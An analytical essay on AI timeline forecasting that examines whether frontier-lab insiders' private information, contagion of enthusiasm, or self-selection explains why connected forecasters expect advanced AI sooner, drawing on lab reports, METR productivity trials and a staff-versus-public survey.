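How much a few months of extra news should change a forecast depends on how much news usually changes it. Suppose that a forecaster's median typically moves by two years over a year of news, meaning that the standard deviation of the yearly change is two years. Suppose also that the median follows a random walk, in which each month's news moves it by an amount that is unrelated to earlier months and of the same typical size. The variances of separate months then add up, so the typical move grows with the square root of the time:

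typical move = yearly move × √(lead in months / 12) = 2 × √(2.5 / 12) ≈ 0.9 years

The median of a lab employee with Shlegeris's 2.5 months of extra news would therefore typically differ from an equally careful outsider's by about 0.9 years. Typical movement grows with the square root of time, so about a fifth of a year's news produces nearly half of a year's movement. The table shows how the difference depends on the length of the lead and on how much the forecaster's median tends to move.

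| Lead over outsiders | Yearly move of 1 year | Yearly move of 2 years | Yearly move of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 months | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 7 months | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 months | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The two-year figure is an assumption, but it is reasonable for people who forecast the automation of coding or research. In the AI Futures Project's early 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in a single quarter. A yearly move of two years corresponds to a typical quarterly move of one year. If every quarter were like the one in the update, his yearly move would be closer to three years.

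The formula gives the size of the difference but not its direction. An outsider cannot know beforehand whether the employee's extra news makes AI look closer or further away, because an outsider who expected that news to shorten her timeline should already have shortened it. Strictly, this applies to the average date and to the probability of arrival by a given year, while a median can drift slightly in a predictable direction. The examples from the labs include both kinds of news. Early knowledge of GPT-4 would have shortened many people's timelines, whereas early knowledge that reinforcement learning on long tasks was not enough, or that the next big training runs had disappointed, would have lengthened them.

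With a lead of only 2.5 months, private information is a poor explanation for a lasting gap in one direction between connected forecasters and others. Suppose connected forecasters had medians five years earlier than those of forecasters equally careful with public evidence. That gap would be more than five times the typical difference for such a lead. It would also close within a few months as the secrets became public, unless new secrets kept favoring earlier dates. A lead this short could make connected forecasters' medians a year earlier than others' one quarter and a year later the next. A gap that lasts for years would require some secrets that stay hidden for years, or another cause, such as contagion, selection, or a difference in how the two groups read the public evidence.

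A 0.9-year move also improves a forecast less than one might expect. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the date has a standard deviation of five years, its variance is 25, and the extra news removes 0.9², or about 0.8, on average. That leaves a variance of 24.2 and a standard deviation of 4.9 years, so her typical error falls by about a month. If the standard deviation were only two years, the same news would reduce it to about 1.8, a more useful gain. Narayanan and colleagues are therefore right about distant milestones, but the same lead helps more as a milestone gets closer and forecasters become surer of the date.

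### Rare but large secrets

The random walk assumes that news arrives steadily in small amounts, but important secrets may be rare and large. Suppose that in any 2.5-month period there is a 1-in-20 chance that a lab is hiding a breakthrough that would bring an informed forecaster's median forward by four years. The standard deviation of the difference between the employee's and outsider's medians is still about 0.9 years, but the difference is usually much smaller. In nineteen periods out of twenty, the employee knows of no breakthrough, which should make her median about two and a half months later than the outsider's. In the twentieth, she knows of one, and the outsider's median is about four years too late.

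In October 2026 OpenAI revealed a mathematical ability in an unreleased model that some people at the company already knew about but almost nobody outside did. The company posted 722 manuscripts by the model, containing solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

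The release is good evidence that the gap in knowledge can be wide, but much weaker evidence that it lasts long, since OpenAI published the results before it released the model. How much the results should change a forecast also depends on the milestone. A forecaster of automated mathematics had strong reason to revise her dates that week, but the results bear less directly on when AI will run a research programme, where the problems are vaguer and the answers harder to check.

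Some of what insiders know and the public misses was never secret. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* described a growing gulf between what insiders saw and what the public heard around the time o3 appeared, when headlines in major newspapers suggested that AI was slowing down. One of its examples was a set of PhD-level science questions. The best model had barely beaten chance on the hardest of them in June 2023, but o1 passed human experts in September 2024 and o3 did better still that December. OpenAI had announced those scores publicly. A friend at a lab who points out such a result shares no private information, yet may improve a forecast more than a rumour would. This is a benefit of living near the labs, although a careful reader elsewhere can get most of it by following the right publications.

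### What the labs publish about AI doing their research

The most relevant inside information for a forecaster like Kokotajlo is how much AI already speeds up AI research. A few years ago an outsider could learn this only from lab employees. The labs now publish figures on it, though the figures don't all measure the same thing.

Anthropic has published the most. By June 2026 Claude, its AI model, was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development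 in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, which is a reason for some caution.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A simple formula reconciles this with the larger-sounding numbers. If AI did a share f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. With f at 26%, that is about 1.35 times. Doubling the speed would require AI to do half the work instantly. The formula is crude, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, and the work Claude leads still takes some time and supervision. Still, a forecaster should not read "80% of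 the code" as a fivefold speedup, which under this formula would require AI to do 80% of all the work instantly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked instead at the tasks that staff hand to AI agents. The agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that the agents managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time when writing the complex code that runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. The 46% can't be used in the formula above because it covers only two-to-four-hour tasks that staff had chosen to give to an agent.

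Google DeepMind reached the most sceptical conclusion. Google's October safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning no clear speed-up of the research process from beginning to end. It added that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Yet according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or measures, but a reader cannot easily tell which one better describes what the lab's employees see.

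The labs disagree partly because they count different things. A company can have AI do a quarter of its research, see agents fail at a quarter or three-quarters of particular jobs, and still struggle to detect a change in its overall pace. But "significantly faster" and "no significant acceleration" are hard to fully reconcile, and the companies may be having different experiences. In that case, a forecaster with friends at Anthropic would hear a more dramatic story than one with friends at Google DeepMind, even if everyone reported honestly. Employees can't settle the matter either, because they have to wait for news of competitors' unreleased work much as outsiders do.

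Publication also lets outsiders learn some of the opinions of senior staff without knowing them personally. Over the Labor Day weekend in September, OpenAI published an earlier account of how AI was speeding up its research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, at the same time, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, one of the best-informed people in the industry, wrote that the acceleration was creating new dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

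The labs still choose what to publish and when. An employee can look at the tasks the agents failed, ask colleagues whether the survey questions made sense, and notice when a promising number comes from one unusual team. Those details would help someone decide how far to trust Anthropic's surveys, which Kokotajlo relied on to estimate the doubling time. They may be the most valuable private information left for someone forecasting the automation of research.

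### How information gets out

Friends at the labs can supply some of these details. Shlegeris said that his contacts in AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, though this includes a reasonable amount that isn't widely known. He said other researchers occasionally volunteer things that sound like leaks of important trade secrets. He also gets what he called "great gossip" about one company from friends at another, because some labs keep good track of rumours about their competitors.

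Information that an employer would approve of sharing may be true but selective, because a company would rather people hear that its new model is impressive than that a training run failed. A leak may be more candid, but it is hard to check, and a forecaster can't cite it in a published forecast without exposing the source. Gossip about a competitor has already passed through at least two people, and any evidence for it may have been lost along the way.

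Kokotajlo once gave an example of the approved kind. In an online discussion before the end of 2025, he noted that people were already using AI heavily for coding, especially at the frontier labs, "according to friends who work at these companies", and he took this as a sign that the automation of AI research was more or less on schedule. His friends gave away no technical secret, and their report was relevant evidence that he could not then have found in a lab's published figures. But the report was informal, and readers could not know how many friends he had asked, whether they were typical of their companies, or how much use counted as "fairly heavy". Anyone can now check the general claim against the labs' later publications, and it was correct.

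Labs restrict some projects to the people working on them, so even employees don't know everything, and an engineer who lives with a forecaster may not know the company's plans. Shlegeris guessed that technical employees know more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and someone like him doesn't. If that gap can be converted simply into months, and employees are 2.5 months ahead of him, the chief executive is less than five months ahead of him.

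Outside evaluators have begun to see more than most friends of lab employees do. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they report, although it can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors from each organisation work inside OpenAI on an agreed set of questions. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

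These arrangements could reduce the advantage of having friends at a lab. When METR publishes what its staff found inside Anthropic, readers everywhere learn it on the same day, from people whose job was to check it. They also put more private information close to the forecasters. Cotra and Greenblatt, whose judgements inform other people's timelines, both work at METR, though not necessarily on the team inside Anthropic. METR's confidentiality rules should keep what that team learns out of Cotra's and Greenblatt's public timelines, but if some of it influences those timelines anyway, readers won't be able to tell how much.

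Employees may also become more careful about what they say to outsiders after a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

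The public record doesn't settle which account is right, but other employees' reading of the episode may affect the flow of information more than its true cause does. Someone who can't tell exactly which conversation led to a dismissal has reason to avoid a wide range of conversations, including ones the company would have allowed. Those allowed conversations would probably decline first, because they depend on employees feeling safe to judge for themselves what they may say. People who were already leaking had accepted the risk of losing their jobs and might be less affected. If this happens, forecasters with friends at OpenAI will hear less from them, and a larger share of what they do hear will be hard to check.

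Shlegeris expected the employees' lead to shrink in the near term, as competition pushed labs to release models faster. He thought it might grow later if one company used AI to accelerate its own research and pulled clearly ahead, because that company would feel less pressure to release its best systems and could keep them for internal use. Labs are also selling more finished products, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying models. Regulation works to reduce the lead. A California law, SB 53, requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally, and Shlegeris thought stronger rules might follow a visible accident.

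He was most concerned about a period in which AI was rapidly improving itself, when gossip might stop and each month would bring much more news than it does today. The calculation above suggests that if employees' lead grew from 2.5 months to ten, and news arrived fast enough to move a median by three years in a year, the typical difference between an employee's median and an outsider's would triple, from 0.9 years to 2.7.

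## How enthusiasm and urgency could pass from labs to forecasters

Unlike a few months' lead in private information, contagion could keep connected forecasters' timelines years shorter than everyone else's. For it to shorten published timelines, four claims must hold:

- Lab employees expect faster progress than their evidence supports.
- They convey those expectations to friends outside the labs.
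- Forecasters among those friends don't discount what they hear enough.
- The excess survives into the dates that the forecasters publish.

Each of the four claims sounds plausible, which makes it easy to overrate the whole argument. If each has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The claims can also be true to different degrees. Employees might exaggerate a lot, but forecasters might discount most of it, leaving a small error in the published date.

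### Motives, money and "The AI Timelines Scam"

A frontier lab has to pay for computing power long before it earns the money back, and investors will fund this only if they expect large returns. Executives therefore have a reason to sound optimistic. Employees who own shares gain from the same optimism, and people whose savings depend on a lab's success may find good news about it easier to believe, so they can pass on hype while believing what they say.

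But commercial motives don't always favour short timelines. A company that predicts its products will soon automate research invites regulation and frightens the public. Google has as much to sell as its competitors, yet it has published the most sceptical account of how much AI speeds up its own research.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a well-known version of the argument from motives in a 2019 essay, "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor thought several pressures were making people's timelines too short. Money and influence go to those who seem to be building powerful AI or protecting the world from it, and both groups look more important if it is coming soon. Secrecy made this worse, because some people who warned that AI was close also said it would be dangerous to publish their reasons, so nobody could check them. Taylor didn't think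 the people involved had to be lying, and in the discussion that followed compared the situation to a pyramid scheme, which works the same way whether or not the person running it admits to himself what it is.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, objected to calling sincere but biased reasoning a scam. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But most of the people he knew pushing short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of those Taylor criticised were AI professors, so he argued that businesses' motives had little bearing on whether their arguments were right. He also thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards almost any other view.

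Another participant answered that nonprofits and academics have even stronger incentives than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because they sell advice, and people want more advice when they are worried. This incentive applies to the AI Futures Project today, because a group that forecasts AI timelines gets more attention, and probably more donations, if it predicts something dramatic before 2030 than if it predicts nothing much before 2060.

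Alexander's point about nonprofits is a good reply to the claim that forecasters shorten their timelines for money, but a weaker one to the contagion argument, under which only the forecasters' friends need a commercial motive. A nonprofit researcher with no lab shares could still pick up a belief from a housemate who owns some.

Lab money could also reach forecasters directly, but few such links are documented. Apart from Epoch AI's commissions and AI stocks, there is one, through its main donor, Coefficient Giving. Anthropic named Dustin Moskovitz among the investors in its first large investment round, announced in May 2021. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from the fortune that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are giving away. A donor with a stake in Anthropic has an interest in the company's success, but having that interest is very different from asking Epoch AI to publish early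 dates. None of these links is a donation from a lab employee to a forecasting group.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

Lab employees may misjudge how much AI helps them even if they never think about their shares. The best evidence that people make this mistake comes from a randomised trial at METR. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large software projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's models of the time.

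Before each task, the developers predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and at the end of the study they estimated how much AI had helped. Outside experts also predicted the result and were paid a small amount for accuracy. The table applies each answer to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 |
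| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 |

AI slowed the developers down, but they finished the study believing it had sped them up. They saved time on writing code and searching for information, but lost more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They could tell which tasks suited AI better, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. But they overestimated how much it helped on all tasks.

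The experts' forecasts are the part of the trial most relevant to the contagion argument. The 54 machine-learning experts included people from frontier labs, whereas the 34 economists were mostly academics and doctoral students. The two groups were wrong by almost the same amount. If enthusiasm inside the labs had caused the error, the machine-learning experts should have done worse. This comparison is rough, because the machine-learning group also included university researchers, and the economists could have absorbed the labs' optimism from the news. Still, it suggests that people almost everywhere overestimated AI coding tools in 2025, even those without friends at a lab.

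METR's later work changed the main result. In August 2025 it began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more, and that the new recruits took 4% less. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it.

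In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analyst who writes as TFD (2026) looked for larger effects within the same data. The average speedup was 6%. It rose to 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and to 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. These speedups are far below what many programmers report, but the data exclude tasks that developers refused to submit.

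The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence that AI slows programmers down now, but it remains good evidence that people can be badly wrong about their own speed. It covered only 16 developers, though, and more than half of them had never used Cursor. Lab employees have much more practice with AI tools and might judge them better.

Even people with practice using AI may make a different mistake, which is to count time saved on work that wasn't worth much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers on the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Suppose a researcher spends an hour getting AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. The gain in speed is tenfold, but if she would only have given two hours to such a dashboard, the gain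 in value is closer to twofold. METR guessed that people answering Anthropic's internal surveys might be reporting the gain in speed and so overstating their productivity.

METR found the same problem among its own staff. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long 5,305 sessions of work by seven staff members would have taken without AI. The apparent time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, but the researcher who did the analysis believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

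Together, these studies make it likely that lab employees overestimate how much AI currently helps them. They are weaker evidence that employees expect too much of future AI, because an engineer could overestimate today's gains and still expect too little of AI in 2030.

### The certainty trough

Engineers who build a technology may be less sure of it than committed people who rely on their work. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance, MacKenzie (1990) proposed that certainty depends on how close someone is to producing the knowledge. The engineers who tested guidance systems knew what could go wrong and had some doubts. People who were committed to the missile programme and used the engineers' results, but produced none themselves, were the most certain. People with no attachment to the programme, or who favoured a rival such as the manned bomber, had the most doubts.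 MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

A forecaster who hears about AI progress from friends at a lab seems to fit that middle position, because she relies on results she didn't produce. It is less clear whether she is committed to the technology. Many connected forecasters want AI development to slow down, which makes them unlike the managers of a missile programme. But they may be committed to the belief that AI will soon be very powerful, especially if they have built their careers on it.

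Forecasters also produce some knowledge themselves. METR's staff run experiments, and in the survey of 349 technical workers they reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group METR examined. Halstead likewise thought the AI Futures Project's own model was too confident. Both cases fit MacKenzie's account of producers. His trough best describes people who only repeat a forecaster's date, but forecasters may also fit it when they depend on others for facts about the labs. Kokotajlo, for example, might be suitably doubtful about his model but too confident about an Anthropic survey that he feeds into it.

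The distinction between producers and users was also a problem for the theory in climate science. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and watched them work. She found it hard to say who was a producer and who was a user, because work on a climate model is spread across many places. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' shortcomings. If AI is similar, an engineer at a lab might be too attached to a method to see its limits, and a sceptical outsider might judge it better.

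The trough concerns how sure people are as well as how soon they expect AI. If connected forecasters were in it, their probability distributions should be too narrow, whatever date they centred on. A clear example would be someone who gave a 50% chance by 2030 and 95% by 2032. Halstead gives a 20% chance that the Automated Coder comes after January 2035 or never, which doesn't look that narrow.

### What OpenAI's staff told their friends in January 2025

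In one well-known public example of lab employees sharing their excitement, the news site Axios reported on 19 January 2025 that several OpenAI employees had been telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. The article also raised expectations that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would announce "super-agents" with PhD-level abilities within weeks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X the next day that the hype was out of control. He said OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) and would not release it the following month, and he told his followers to "cut your expectations 100x". Earlier that month, Altman had helped raise those expectations by writing that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build such a system.

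OpenAI's releases over the next few weeks were much closer to Altman's warning than to the rumours. Operator, an agent that used a web browser, came out on 23 January and was slow and needed a lot of supervision. Deep research, which searched the web and wrote long reports, followed on 2 February and impressed many people, though it made mistakes. GPT-4.5 came out at the end of February and had a muted reception. A forecaster who had heard the rumours and moved much of her probability to 2025 would have made a bad mistake.

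The excitement looks more justified over 2025 as a whole. OpenAI released the full version of o3 in April and a coding agent, Codex, in May. In July, one of its experimental models achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and GPT-5 followed in August. According to METR's estimates at the time, the length of task that OpenAI's best model could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, to about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. This was roughly a 3.5-fold increase in eight months, whereas METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months would have produced a 2.2-fold increase. By early 2026, METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI.

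So the employees were right that something important was happening, and a friend who took their remarks as a sign of somewhat faster progress would have done well. But she couldn't tell from the remarks how much faster, because an employee might be "jazzed and spooked" by a research breakthrough or just by a good demonstration. OpenAI had also announced o3 and its test results a month earlier, and she couldn't tell whether the employees were mostly reacting to o3 or had seen something newer. If they were mostly reacting to o3 and she had already read the results, she should hardly have changed her forecast, whereas something newer would have justified a larger change.

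The episode also shows how a claim can grow as it spreads. The claim of "super-agents" within weeks went well beyond what the employees reportedly told their friends. Someone who had heard the same thing from a friend at OpenAI and then read the story online could also have double-counted it, if that friend was one of the story's sources.

### Alarm and the culture around the labs

Jasmine Sun's interviews suggest that lab researchers pass on worry as well as enthusiasm. In the conversation with Qureshi, recorded in June 2026, Sun described hour-long talks with researchers at frontier labs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. Most of them, whatever their politics, told her off the record that they expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within the next few years. Sun called this a "quiet consensus".

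People selling a product would have little reason to say this privately to a journalist who couldn't quote them by name, so the interviews are decent evidence that lab researchers sincerely believe AI will soon do a great deal of work. The belief could still be wrong, and their sincerity may help it spread, since a listener who would discount a sales pitch has less reason to discount a friend who looks frightened. Some of the researchers were also worried about their own future. Sun heard people talk of securing it before AI created a "permanent underclass", a fear that could make a person feel that time is short whatever the technical evidence.

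Sun thought these circles were insular. She knew researchers in San Francisco who were excited about a universal basic income and endless leisure, and did not realise how little this appealed to most Americans, who want to work. Their mistake shows that a belief can go unchallenged when everyone nearby shares it, although people can misjudge the public and still understand their own technology perfectly well.

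Status incentives in Silicon Valley are also mixed. According to Sun, "doomer" is the lowest-status label there, while people admire founders who promise to build something disruptive. One start-up, Mechanize, advertises that it will automate all human labour. A person can gain status in that culture by predicting that AI will soon do everything, provided they sound enthusiastic about it. Forecasters who worry about AI don't gain that status in Silicon Valley at large, although they may gain it among themselves.

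People can also pick up alarm without learning the reasons for it. In an online discussion around the time of Taylor's essay, one participant said that people in the AI-risk field spoke about timelines in hushed tones and rarely explained why they were worried. He compared them to a herd that runs because its leaders are running, and thought this was often rational but worrying when the leaders would not say what they had seen. Outsiders can easily allege this kind of influence, though, and the allegation can itself spread by rumour. The same participant had heard that an industry researcher's talk about short timelines had frightened the staff of an entire nonprofit, and he had half believed this for about two years. Someone better informed replied that the idea of the staff deferring to that researcher was "not even remotely reasonable".

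### Whether forecasters discount what they hear

Connected forecasters know about these problems, and some of them discount the labs' claims heavily. METR ran the trial in which developers misjudged their own speed. Its staff's low answers in the later survey suggest that they learned from the trial, although METR admitted that they might have overcorrected or might do work that AI helps less with.

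Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a more direct attempt to correct for exaggeration at a lab. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI sped up nothing else. Under a standard economic model, a researcher's total output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to roughly 2.5, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. The estimate excludes any help with tasks other than coding, which partly explains why it is lower than the average in Anthropic's staff survey. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with it.

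Even a careful figure like this could mislead once it leaves the page. It describes the output of a researcher, whereas the speed of a lab's progress also depends on its computing power. Kwa cited a formula from Greenblatt in which progress rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55, if computing power stays the same:

speed of progress = 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.7

A speedup of 1.7 times is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace. But someone who is told at dinner that "METR thinks Anthropic is going two and a half times faster" would hear a much more dramatic claim, even though nobody who passed it on had exaggerated.

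Kokotajlo's August forecast shows how much he discounted Anthropic's staff surveys. Suppose he had taken them at face value, with an uplift of 4 in March 2026 and uplift minus one doubling every two months. Reaching an uplift of 20 would take log₂(19/3), or about 2.7, doublings, so the Automated Coder would have been due in August 2026, the month he was writing. He instead chose an uplift of 2 and a five-month doubling time, which made it due 21 months later.

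That is a large discount, but an uplift of 2 could still be too high, because people who start from an extreme number and adjust it often stop too soon. Under the formula, if Kokotajlo had kept his five-month doubling time but accepted an uplift of 4 today, his date would have moved forward by only eight months. If he had kept the uplift of 2 but accepted a two-month doubling time, it would have moved by more than a year. This suggests that steady exaggeration by lab employees distorts this kind of forecast less than a growing bias would, and Kokotajlo's defence of the surveys could not rule out a growing bias.

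When forecasters write down their assumptions, readers have a chance to catch the influence of enthusiasm or urgency. In a 2025 online discussion of timeline models, one participant said the models sometimes implied later dates than the prevailing mood did. Someone who forecasts from general impressions doesn't give critics a specific assumption to question, such as a doubling time, so this influence probably affects informal timelines more than the AI Futures Project's published ones.

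The wish to seem respectable pushes forecasters the other way. Taylor accepted that there was also pressure towards mainstream opinions, which in 2019 meant medium or long timelines. One of the essay's critics argued that AI researchers as a whole were not biased towards short timelines, because many of them associated short timelines with hype and feared that the field would lose credibility and funding if a bubble burst, as it had in earlier "AI winters". A forecaster also takes a bigger personal risk by naming a near date, because she can be shown to be wrong within a few years, whereas a forecast of 2060 won't be tested until she has retired.

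This pressure seems to have misled some careful people. Six years after the discussion of Taylor's essay, a participant who had worried about AI hype returned to say they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. Whatever their incentives, the boosters were right in 2019 that people were underrating AI. Forecasters who discounted everything the boosters said because of those incentives would have made worse forecasts.

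## Who chooses to work and live near a lab

If a forecaster already expected advanced AI to arrive soon when she first met people at a frontier lab, her friends there can't have given her that belief, though they may have strengthened it.

People who expect machines to do most research within ten years have several reasons to work or live near a lab. They might join one to build those machines, to make them safer or to own shares, or they might move to the Bay Area and forecast AI full-time. Someone who thinks this is sixty years off has little reason to do any of these things.

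### Beliefs that came before the ties

The clearest cases are among the labs' founders. At the end of 2009, when no frontier lab yet existed to persuade him, Shane Legg wrote on his blog that he had spent ten years predicting roughly human-level AI for 2025, and that his average estimate was now 2028. He co-founded DeepMind the following year.

Many of Anthropic's early staff probably also held their beliefs about AI before they joined. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and few people would join such a company without expecting AI to become very powerful. But the article also counts "IPO hopefuls" among the parties to the clash. Someone who joined mainly for the shares needn't have had strong views on timelines, so selection for these beliefs may be weaker among recent recruits.

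Among independent forecasters, Kokotajlo left an unusually detailed record. In August 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI, he published *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. He wrote an imagined history of each year from 2022 to 2026, taking the earlier years as given. The words "median future" show that he meant it as a serious forecast, and he planned to continue until the story reached something like a singularity, extinction or utopia. On some points he expected progress to be slower than it was. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, but he had predicted this for 2025.

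He also kept his views after he left OpenAI. When he resigned in 2024, he risked millions of dollars in equity, according to 80,000 Hours, by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. A wish to protect his shares is therefore a poor explanation for his later forecasts.

This is good evidence that OpenAI did not teach Kokotajlo to expect fast progress, but he may have had earlier contact with people from the labs. In the essay, he praised stories about AI disasters by Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant wondered whether the best-informed people in the small AI subculture of 2021 would have found the essay a rather boring default prediction. If so, Kokotajlo might have picked up some of his predictions from that subculture. The essay also stops before AI automates research, so it can't show how far his median moved while he was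 at OpenAI.

Karnofsky's published figures changed little during his years on OpenAI's board. In 2016, the year before he joined, he gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and in 2021 he gave more than 10% by 2036. Both figures are minimums, so his actual estimate could have changed a lot. Friendships are also harder to date than jobs, so a forecast made before someone's first formal tie to a lab may still have come after years of conversation.

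An older comparison covers more people. In 2015 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, sorted 95 public predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950, by who had made them. For each person, it used the earliest year by which they seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. The table gives the medians for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Median year |
|---|---|
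| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

AI Impacts divided the 95 predictions among four groups and two periods, so these groups were small. Still, people who had chosen to work on general AI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. Futurists gave almost the same date as the general AI researchers, though most of them did no such research, so inside knowledge doesn't explain the gap very well. Both groups had chosen to devote their time to the subject.

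AI Impacts pointed out that a field can be too optimistic even if nobody in it started with a bias. Suppose that human-level AI is 30 years away and that people's estimates form a bell curve around 30 years with a standard deviation of 10. If only people whose estimates are below 25 years enter the field, their average estimate will be 18.6 years. That is more than 11 years too early, although the estimates of the whole population were right on average.

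### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Lab employees and the public now have very different expectations of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 US adults. According to a Korean account of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), Anthropic polled its own staff in August, and the firm Morning Consult polled the public the same month through an opt-in online panel. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

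| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

(The figures for US adults in the second and third rows cover people with jobs, and the 26% covers people who use AI at work.)

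The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Counting them as not expecting the discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The employees who replied may have been keener on AI than those who didn't. When Morning Consult repeated the poll in September, the public's figure had risen to 44%. But these problems are too small to account for most of the 52-point gap.

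Private information is one possible explanation. Anthropic's employees certainly see more AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the gap to this daily exposure. Sacher and colleagues also think the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in how they reason about it. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

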